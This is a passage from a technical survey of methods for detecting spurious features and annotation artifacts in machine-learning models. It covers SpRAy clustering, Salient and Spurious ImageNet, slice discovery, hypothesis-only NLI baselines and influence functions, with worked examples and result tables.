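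The network's aeroplane decisions depended mostly on the aeroplane itself, and the strips were only a secondary cue. That clustering found them is still good evidence for the method, because the researchers had read heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand without noticing the problem. The strips weren't in the stored photographs, so finding artifacts of this kind requires inspecting the inputs as the model receives them.

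### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can compare the eigenvalues of twenty classes by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues ordered the classes by the second eigenvalue, which is small when a class's maps nearly split into separate clusters. For the Fisher vector model, "horse" came first and "boat" second. The boat maps contained weakly connected clusters in which the model relied on water. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so Anders and colleagues replaced the visual comparison with a score.

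Their score measures how well the clusters separate in the spectral embedding. If $\phi$ is the position of one map, $\mu_k$ the centre of cluster $c_k$ and $\mu$ the centre of all the maps, the spread within and between clusters is

$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k}\sum_{\phi \in c_k}(\phi-\mu_k)(\phi-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top .$$

Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions along which the spread between clusters is largest compared with the spread within them. In one dimension, the clusters {0, 1} and {10, 11} have a between-cluster spread of 50 and a within-cluster spread of 1. If the second cluster were {2, 3}, the between-cluster spread would be only 2. Anders and colleagues compute a normalised separability score $R(C)$ for each of several ways of clustering the same maps, and average them:

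$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C).$$

$\mathbb{K}$ is the set of clusterings, which can differ in the number of clusters. Averaging over them avoids having to decide in advance how many clusters a class contains.

They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they built a training set in which about 20% of that digit's images were coloured and everything else was white, then trained a network on it. To check whether the network had learned to use the colour, they coloured every validation image and measured how often the network predicted the digit that had been coloured in training.

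For classes 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the score $\tau$ was high and accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%, so SpRAy correctly indicated an artifact. For class 1, the score was also high, although the colour caused comparatively little confusion. For class 8, the model misclassified many coloured images as 8, but $\tau$ was close to zero. SpRAy therefore missed a simple artifact present in a fifth of the class, which shows that a model with a low score may still rely on an artifact.

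On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$ scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and decided by eye whether each contained a likely artifact. Among the 20 highest, $\tau$ ranked classes with a suspected artifact well above those without one. In the other two sets they found suspected artifacts only occasionally, and the ranking was close to random. They acknowledge that these judgements depend on their own understanding of the pictures and class descriptions. The score is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but the experiment doesn't give a reliable rate of missed artifacts.

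The clusters they inspected included these:

| Class | What the pictures in the cluster shared |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | The same watermark |
| Carton | A watermark in Chinese characters at the centre, and one in Latin letters at the bottom right |
| Stole | Mannequins, with high relevance on their heads |
| Laptop | Nearly identical pictures of one laptop on a white background |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
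| Swimming trunks | Men's bare upper bodies |

The Latin watermark on the cartons also appears in other classes. The swimming trunks class shows why a person still has to inspect the clusters rather than rely on the score. Anders and colleagues divided its maps into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much each contributed to the class's separability. The top two clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the upper bodies came third. An investigator who looked only at the top-ranked cluster would have found nothing wrong.

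### A test with known artifacts

In most of these examples, nobody knew beforehand which pictures contained the artifact, so nobody could count SpRAy's errors. Delzer and Bender counted them on data with known artifact labels to find out whether SpRAy could supply the group labels that many methods for correcting biased models require.

They used five collections, each with two classes. In *Squares*, a synthetic set, the class depends on the brightness of a small square and the artifact is the brightness of the background. *CelebA Smiling* is the set described earlier of faces with a bold or faint watermark. In *CelebA Blond*, the task is to classify hair colour and the artifact is the person's gender. *Camelyon17* contains microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose images have different colour casts. In *Follicles*, the task is to recognise the growth stage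 of ovarian follicles from their cell layers, but size also correlates with the stage.

Every collection except Follicles has two versions of 1,000 samples, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has the artifact and 98% of the other class lacks it, so two of the four combinations of class and artifact have only 10 samples each. In the asymmetric version, half of one class has the artifact, but only 10 samples of the other class do. Follicles, with 1,507 images, kept its natural imbalance.

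These conditions are much harder than those in the digit experiment. The rare pictures make up 2% of their class, compared with 20% for the coloured images in that experiment. Delzer and Bender chose small data sets because medical data are often scarce.

The table shows how SpRAy did on the rarest groups. The last column is calculated from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

| Data set | Rare group | True size | Size according to SpRAy | Correctly included |
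|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 |
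| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |

For asymmetric Smiling and both versions of Blond, they could not get any usable labels. (In the text they name the symmetric version of Smiling as the failure, but their tables include results for it.) For symmetric Camelyon17, they had labels only for the cancerous tissue. In the asymmetric version, SpRAy identified nine of the ten rare cancer images, but only about two thirds of its labels for the healthy tissue were correct, where guessing would get half right. On Follicles, 63% of the growing follicles that it labelled as small were small.

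Overall accuracy can be misleading, as the symmetric Smiling set shows. It had 10 unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in this group, but only 20% belonged there, so it found 6 of the 10 and wrongly included 24 faces with a faint watermark. Among the smiling faces, it found 7 of the 10 with a faint watermark and wrongly included 5 others. In total, 964 of the 1,000 labels were correct, but labelling every smiling face "bold" and every unsmiling face "faint" would get 980 right without finding any of the exceptions.

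Even these labels required a lot of human work. Delzer and Bender tried four standard clustering algorithms on the spectral embeddings, and only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, occasionally produced acceptable labels. The researchers suspect that the algorithms couldn't handle the extreme differences in group size, so they plotted the maps with t-SNE and a similar program, UMAP, and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. UMAP often split the majority group into several pieces, each of which looks like a separate way of making decisions. This could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

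The result also depended heavily on which layer of the network the maps came from. For Squares, a middle layer separated bright and dark backgrounds clearly, while the second-to-last layer fragmented the majority group. For the other collections, the last few layers usually worked best. The readability of the heatmaps did not indicate which settings were right. Some clear heatmaps of faces led to poor clusters, and some unclear heatmaps of squares led to excellent ones. Delzer and Bender conclude that good clustering depends on whether the maps within a group share a consistent pattern that differs from those of other groups.

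The researchers knew what the artifact was while they made these choices, so they could recognise a good plot and adjust the settings until they got one. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results for some of the sets. The table therefore shows what SpRAy can achieve when its user knows the artifact, and the method is likely to be less successful when the artifact is unknown.

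Some of the failures would still have been useful in a real investigation. In symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped some images of healthy tissue by a black bar that covered part of the image. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it was a possible artifact that nobody had planted. The Blond pictures often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not test whether the models relied on them. Such clusters would distract someone who needs labels for one particular artifact, but they give someone searching for unknown artifacts features to investigate.

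### Training on imperfect labels

Delzer and Bender used the SpRAy labels to correct the biased models and compared the results with corrections based on the true labels. They tested four methods that need to know the groups:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equally many samples from each group.
- Group DRO trains the whole model further, giving more weight to groups on which it does badly.
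- P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the artifact, and removes that component from every sample.
- RR-ClArC uses the same kind of direction, but trains the model to be less sensitive to it.

The table shows the average of the four groups' accuracies, in per cent. Each cell gives the result with true labels on the left and with SpRAy labels on the right.

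| Data set | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
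| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

On the smiling faces, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy by 17.4 percentage points with true labels but by only 5.7 with SpRAy labels. DFR also did worse with SpRAy labels, as we would expect, because it takes equal numbers of images from each group and four fifths of the images labelled as one group belonged to other groups.

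The wrong labels harmed RR-ClArC mainly when the researchers chose between candidate models. They trained many versions with different settings and kept the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation set, where each rare group had only two samples. With SpRAy labels, the 20 versions that scored best on this set varied widely on the test data. The twelfth-ranked version would have done about as well as the best model trained with true labels, so the estimated direction of the artifact was good enough, but the mislabelled validation samples led the researchers to choose a worse model. On Follicles, the same problem left RR-ClArC less accurate than the uncorrected model, and choosing a version by validation score worked about as well as choosing one at random.

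Some results improved with the worse labels. Group DRO gained 3.3 points on the smiling faces, and its accuracy on the worst group rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. The wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, and with only two validation samples, chance can easily decide which model looks best. Even on Squares, where the labels were nearly perfect, P-ClArC dropped by 9 points on one version and RR-ClArC rose by 7 on the other. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence about label quality. The table also leaves out the four sets for which SpRAy gave no adequate labels, so it shows SpRAy at its best. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no group labels, reached 79.6% on the smiling faces.

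### Artifacts without a fixed shape or place

In *DORA*, Bykov and colleagues argue that SpRAy misses artifacts that lack a consistent shape and position. This is true for maps of the input pixels. Suppose a model puts all its relevance on a tag that fills one cell of the 20 by 20 grid. Two maps with the tag in the same cell have a distance of 0. If the tag is in different cells, the distance is $\sqrt{2}$. It would also be $\sqrt{2}$ if the second cell showed part of a horse, because the calculation doesn't use what the cells show. The two separate clusters of tagged horse pictures are a mild example of this problem.

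The usual solution is to cluster maps from a deeper layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces scores for these layers on its way back to the pixels. If one channel in such a layer responds to tags, adding up its relevance over all positions gives a similar number wherever the tag is. Anders and colleagues tried maps from several depths, and the swimming trunks separated best at an intermediate layer, where the cluster of upper bodies appeared. This supports using deeper layers, since bodies vary in outline and position. Squares supports it too, because the artifact there was the brightness of the whole background, which has no distinctive shape, and maps from a middle layer gave almost perfect labels.

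Pixel maps can also capture some features of this kind. In the digit experiment, Anders and colleagues kept separate relevance values for the red, green and blue channels instead of adding them up. This preserved information about colour even though every handwritten digit has a different outline.

So the objection is too broad as a claim about SpRAy in general, but using deeper layers introduces its own difficulties. The laptops and mountain bikes separated best at the input and less well deeper in the network. An investigator who doesn't know what kind of artifact to expect would have to examine several layers. The failures on gender and on part of Camelyon17 also show that deeper maps don't reliably capture complex or subtle features, though the rare groups were so small that we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the features themselves. A fairer test would move the same artifact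 around the picture while keeping the group sizes fixed, then compare maps from the input with maps from deeper layers.

Deeper maps are also harder for a person to interpret. A pixel map can be laid over the picture, where a bright corner draws attention to a tag. A map from a deep layer scores channels, so there is no comparable picture to look at. The investigator gets a set of images that the model treated alike and has to work out what they have in common. This is easy for a cluster of bare upper bodies, but a slight colour difference between images from two hospitals is much easier to overlook.

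## Ranking and grouping images for a person to inspect

An investigator can rank images by how strongly they activate one feature inside the network, instead of clustering maps. The top images all activate that feature, which makes it easier to work out what they have in common. Like SpRAy, this method needs class labels but no artifact labels.

### Five units for each class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, ranked ImageNet pictures in this way, using the 2,048 units in the last layer before the class scores. Each class score is a weighted sum of these units' activations. Their network was adversarially robust, meaning that its training included images altered slightly to mislead it. Units in such networks often respond to something a person can recognise. Altering an image to activate one of these units more strongly usually produces a visible pattern, whereas in an ordinary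 network the change tends to look like noise.

Inspecting 2,048 units for every class would take too long, so they chose five per class. For class $i$, they averaged the activation $r_j$ of each unit over the training images that the network assigned to the class, then multiplied the average by the unit's weight:

$$\text{IV}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}.$$

A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 point to the average score. Singla and Feizi picked the five units that add the most points and sent them to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

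For each unit, the workers saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps and versions altered to activate it even more. The altered versions help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one unit's heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs. They decided whether the unit's focus was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each unit, and Singla and Feizi called it spurious if most answered "separate object" or "background".

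The study collected 5,800 judgements on 1,160 units across 232 classes. Based on the workers' answers, 160 units in 93 classes were classed as spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. Spurious units were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so inspecting more units per class would probably reveal more artifacts.

Singla and Feizi then checked whether a verdict based on five images also holds for others. For each spurious unit, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class, and showed workers the top five and bottom five of these. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers said the heatmaps in both sets highlighted the same thing. This took another 800 judgements. The method needs few human judgements to find many images that contain an artifact, but it doesn't show which of the remaining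 images lack it, so the labels are incomplete.

To test whether ordinary models use these features, they added noise to the highlighted regions. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. Larger regions receive more noise in total, which could exaggerate the difference, but the trends were similar when they made the amounts of noise comparable.

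The workers decided only whether a feature belonged to the object, not whether it was a legitimate clue for the task. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may miss features with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender.

### From single units to components

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for *harmful* spurious features, meaning those that can make a model predict a class when the object is absent. A bird feeder is harmful in this sense if a model classifies a picture of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird".

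Their method also uses the last layer of a robust network. If $\phi(x)$ lists the activations for image $x$, and $w_k$ lists the weights for class $k$, then multiplying them entry by entry gives each unit's contribution to the class score $f_k$:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x), \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_j \psi_k(x)_j + b_k .$$

Here $b_k$ is a constant. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these contributions vary most among the training images of the class. If $v_l$ is one such direction, $s_l$ the sum of its entries and $m_k$ the average contribution list, the component's contribution to the score is

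$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l \, v_l^\top\big(\psi_k(x) - m_k\big), \qquad f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x).$$

Suppose one unit adds 4 points to the score of every hummingbird picture, and another adds 2 points only to the 15% that show a feeder. Singla and Feizi's ranking would place the second unit far below the first, because its average contribution is only 0.3 points. But the first principal component consists of the second unit alone, because the first unit's contribution doesn't vary. The component's $\alpha$ is 1.7 for pictures with a feeder and −0.3 for the rest, so sorting by $\alpha$ puts the pictures with a feeder at the top. In a real network, a component usually combines many units.

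If an artifact contributed equally to every picture of a class, it would be part of the constant, and no component would represent it. Ranking units by their average contribution would be better at finding such an artifact.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance. For each of these, they had software start from a plain grey image and change it to increase $\alpha$. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's generated image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha$, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if three conditions held:

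- The generated image mainly showed something other than the object.
- All five training images contained that thing.
- The heatmaps were mostly off the object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 10,000 components. The researcher marked 337 components and a second person rejected 15 of them, leaving 322 in 230 classes (233 in the preprint). Nobody rechecked the unmarked components, so the second check could remove false alarms but not find missed artifacts.

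Neuhaus and colleagues report that Singla and Feizi's approach, applied to all of ImageNet, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The two studies' totals aren't directly comparable because they used different networks, numbers of candidates and criteria. On the other study's network, Neuhaus and colleagues' top five components showed more varied groups of pictures than the top five units did. For hummingbirds, all five units selected similar pictures, and none picked out the feeder.

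### Real images without the object

A generated image is weak evidence about photographs, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real pictures that contained the feature but not the object. They sorted nine million photographs from OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha$. From the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class, they kept the pictures that lacked the object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. This left 77 pictures for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", where the feature was graffiti.

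OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, and many of the 77 pictures showed red flowers instead. The component labeled "bird feeder" therefore responded to other things too, which the five training images alone might not have revealed. The researchers added feeder pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Some showed bees on a feeder, and the classifiers predicted "hummingbird" for these even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

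Unlike adding noise or covering part of a picture, this test uses unedited photographs, so traces of editing can't mislead the model. It also doesn't require anyone to outline objects. But it needs pictures that show the artifact without the object or the object without the artifact, and a private medical collection may have none.

From these searches, the researchers built *Spurious ImageNet*, which has 75 pictures for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree that each picture showed the artifact and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to predict the class. A model's score for a class is the chance that it gives the class a higher probability on a randomly chosen genuine test picture than on a randomly chosen artifact picture (the area under the curve, or AUC). A model that ignores the artifact should score close to 1. A score of 0.5 for hummingbirds would mean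 that the model's confidence doesn't separate them from feeders.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

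Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, raised ConvNeXt-L's score considerably. One likely reason is that flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes in that collection, so a model has to tell them apart from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in score, since VOLO-D5 and the second ConvNeXt-L are about equally accurate. The averages also hide bad cases such as "flagpole" and "bookshop", which remained strongly affected even in models with the extra training.

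The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an artifact causes errors in practice, because the researchers selected pictures that had already misled at least two classifiers. The robust network is also at a disadvantage, because its activations determined which pictures were ranked first.

Neuhaus and colleagues also use the components to correct the network, by subtracting the contribution of each component marked as spurious from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. This raised the robust network's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Because they had used $\alpha$ both to make the correction and to choose the pictures, they also collected ten pictures for each of three classes without using any model. The uncorrected network classified seven of the ten pictures of flags without a pole as "flagpole",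 and the corrected network classified none of them that way. For feeders without hummingbirds, such errors fell only from six to three.

### Models that answer questions about images

Many newer vision systems are language models that accept images and answer questions about them. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models have the same weakness, using the 100 ImageNet classes from Spurious ImageNet and two other image collections. It used software in place of a human inspector. GPT-4, a language model, suggested up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and an object detector ranked the pictures by how clearly each thing was present. *SpurLens* then asked the tested model whether it could see the object, and compared its answers on the top and bottom pictures of each ranking.

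Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in only 83% of pictures with unusual surroundings, such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the most influential cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Adding a note about the misleading cue to the question made no meaningful difference.

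Some of these gaps may have other causes. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden, much as the horses jumping hurdles were easier to recognise because of their pose. Choosing the cue with the largest gap also tends to exaggerate the effect, although Hosseini and colleagues found larger gaps than in a random comparison. They say the method aims to find some strong cues reliably, not all of them. It is unlikely to find a photographer's tag, because GPT-4 suggests things that usually accompany an object and does not look at the data set.

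*DASH* (2025) describes a broader search for cases where these models report objects that aren't there. It searches ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, using either text queries written by a language model or images generated to deceive the tested model. It keeps real images in which the model reports an object that an object detector doesn't find. It then retrieves similar images, tests whether they cause the same mistake, and clusters those that do. A person can then inspect groups of recurring mistakes instead of a long list of separate ones. However, if the detector misses a real object, a correct answer can be counted as a mistake.

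### Grouping a model's mistakes

*Slice discovery* looks for groups of samples on which a model makes unusually many mistakes. It needs a validation set with class labels to identify wrong predictions. Some methods group samples by recorded information, such as the hospital, while others cluster them by the model's internal activations. A person then examines the groups with high error rates and tries to explain them.

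Barlow, a method that Singla and Feizi discuss, shows how this works. It first selects the features that are most informative about whether the model fails. It then builds a decision tree, which splits the samples by how strongly they activate these features until some branches contain mostly mistakes. The measure for selecting features is mutual information. If $E$ records whether a prediction is wrong and $F$ is a feature, then

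$$I(F;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid F),$$

where $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about $E$, and $H(E \mid F)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $F$ is known.

Suppose a model classifies birds only by their background, and the validation set has 95 waterbirds on water and 5 on land. The model misclassifies only the 5 on land. The uncertainty about errors among the waterbirds, $H(E)$, is 0.29 bits, and knowing the background removes all of it, so the method selects the background and finds the group of waterbirds on land. Without those five pictures, the model makes no mistakes on waterbirds. $H(E)$ is then 0, so $I(F;E)$ is 0 for every feature, even though the model still relies entirely on the background.

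Slice discovery can therefore find an artifact only if the validation set contains samples on which the artifact misleads the model. On ImageNet, the water jet that models associate with fireboats would qualify, because it also appears in pictures of fountains and causes errors there. An empty bird feeder usually wouldn't, because ImageNet has no class for it. Singla and Feizi's results suggest that this is a practical problem. They illustrate 15 classes in which noise on a spurious feature did much more damage than noise on part of the object, and in 11 of these the model was more than 95% accurate. A method that looks for mistakes would have had little to work with. (Their own ranking avoids this problem because it doesn't use mistakes.)

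A high error rate doesn't prove that an artifact is responsible. A model may make many errors on a group of blurred photographs because the objects are hard to see.

### Finding several shortcuts and their locations

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, combine grouping with attribution maps to show where in the image an artifact might be. Their method requires a suspected attribute with labels, such as a patient's sex. They compare three models:

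- The audited model performs the task and may rely on the attribute.
- The baseline model performs the same task, but its training data contain roughly equal numbers of each combination of class and attribute.
- The attribute model predicts the attribute itself.

For each image, they divide the three attribution maps into a grid and rank the cells. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the ranked maps of the audited, attribute and baseline models. They fit $u$ and $v$ each as a linear function of $w$, keep the residuals (the parts that $w$ doesn't explain), and correlate them. Exchanging the roles of $v$ and $w$ gives a second score:

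$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \text{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\big), \qquad \rho_{\text{task}} = \text{corr}\big(r_{u|v},\, r_{w|v}\big).$$

A high $\rho_{\text{sc}}$ means the audited model's map resembles the attribute model's map in ways the baseline doesn't explain. A high $\rho_{\text{task}}$ means the audited model's map resembles the baseline's map in ways the attribute model doesn't explain.

Each correlation is a sum over grid cells, so the cells with positive terms show where the agreement comes from. The researchers join the two resulting maps for each image, then use non-negative matrix factorisation to describe every image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns. SpRAy, by contrast, groups the maps of a single model.

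They tested this on five data sets, after strengthening the correlation between class and attribute in the training data. For chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex. The patterns the audited model shared with the attribute model were concentrated around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while those it shared with the baseline were on the lungs. For tissue images from different medical centres, both kinds of pattern were mostly diffuse, so the maps were less informative.

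To see whether the patterns help an inspector find mistakes, Achara and colleagues estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images. They used these rates to rank the other half and measured what percentage of the errors in that half were in the top 20% of images. A random 20% of images would contain about 20% of the errors. The table compares this ranking with ranking by low $\rho_{\text{task}}$ alone. Each cell gives the percentage for a vision transformer on the left and a ResNet (a convolutional network) on the right.

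| Data set | Task and attribute | Eight patterns | Low $\rho_{\text{task}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour, gender | 63.5 / 59.3 | 64.8 / 63.5 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs, sex | 57.1 / 40.2 | 60.8 / 43.0 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type, background | 48.1 / 73.8 | 46.2 / 79.5 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour, medical centre | 43.4 / 46.2 | 55.3 / 53.6 |
| ISIC2019 | Melanoma, image source | 40.2 / 31.5 | 44.2 / 34.5 |

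The patterns beat random selection in every case, but the single score beat the patterns in nine of ten. When the patterns also included the negative terms, they beat the single score in nine of ten cases, usually by a small margin. However, those terms mark places where the maps disagree, so they don't help locate the evidence that two models share. The patterns are therefore more useful for showing an inspector where to look than for finding errors.

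The test sets contained equal numbers of each combination of class and attribute, so combinations that were rare in training made up half the images. Mistakes caused by the attribute would be much rarer in a test set that kept the training correlation. The selections also varied when the researchers retrained the models. The top 20% from two runs shared 26% to 53% of their images, compared with 20% expected by chance.

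To test whether the marked regions matter, Achara and colleagues covered an eighth of each image. On Waterbirds, covering the regions shared with the baseline lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Covering the regions shared with the attribute model raised accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst groups. The maps therefore located regions that the model needed for the task, but the evidence that they located artifacts was weaker. The audited model also doesn't necessarily use every marked cell, because a positive term can come from a cell that both models rank lower than expected.

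Achara and colleagues suggest first using slice discovery to propose attributes, then applying their method to each one. This would help with artifacts that cause errors in the validation set, but the investigator would need some other reason to suspect an artifact that causes none.

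## Tracing predictions to training examples and recurring words in text

An artifact in text can be a single word, so an investigator can look for candidates by counting how often each word appears with each label, whereas an artifact in a photograph is a pattern of pixels that somebody has to recognise. Researchers have studied text artifacts most closely in *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of predicting whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction), given another sentence, the premise.

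### How annotators leave clues to the label

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, two widely used NLI datasets, by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) suggests that workers adopted habits to write quickly, such as replacing "dog" with "animal" for an entailed sentence, adding a purpose or a cause for a neutral one, and often using a negation for a contradiction. It calls the resulting patterns *annotation artifacts*. Some may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailed sentence for a premise about two dogs running through a field, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of entailed hypotheses.

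To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word $w$ and each class $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

Suppose "never" appears in 3% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, 1% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing "never", and the PMI would be 0. If the actual figure is 2%, the PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. In SNLI, the words with high PMI for contradiction included "nobody" and "no", but also "cat", probably because many premises describe dogs. Length was also a clue to the label, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short.

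No single word predicts the label of many examples. Each of the five words most associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. To measure how well these clues predict labels together, the researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone.

| Test set | Always guessing the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
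| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Each of these examples can still have the correct label, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the artifact. The artifact lies in how often a word appears with each label, which also makes it hard to remove. If an investigator deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in entailed and neutral hypotheses and become a clue to those labels.

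Such clues also appear in hypotheses written by large language models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on these too. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on other language models' hypotheses than on the crowd-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the models produce some of the same clues.

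### What a hypothesis-only test can prove

A good hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses contain information about the labels, but not that a classifier trained on both sentences uses it. Similarly, a classifier trained only on silences can't show what a classifier trained on full recordings relies on.

Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence that models use the artifacts by splitting each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full classifiers scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The gap is consistent with this, but they also point out that easy examples contain genuine inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". A model that had learned that dogs are animals could do well on those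 examples without relying on artifacts.

Editing the premise tests more directly whether a model uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer. Models given both the premise and the hypothesis used the edited premises, even when the hypothesis pointed strongly to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the same idea to more tasks and found that some models rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

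The same uncertainty affects tests of newer systems. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on features such as single words and word pairs from 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models. On several benchmarks, the classifiers could predict the correct answers well above chance. Some language models did better on the questions these classifiers got right, but there were exceptions, and the researchers call their findings inconclusive.

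A dataset can contain artifacts even if a hypothesis-only classifier scores poorly on it. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. This overlap is a clue to entailment, but a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect it because it isn't given the premise.

### Estimating the effect of one training example

Word counts describe a data set, regardless of which model is trained on it. An *influence function* estimates how a particular model's prediction would have changed if one training example had been missing. Finding the exact answer for every example would require retraining the model once per example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted influence functions from statistics to modern machine learning.

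Write $\ell(z, \theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. Training has found parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta)$, so the gradient of $L$ is zero there. Now give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift by some small amount $\Delta$, and at the new minimum the total gradient is again zero:

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0 .$$

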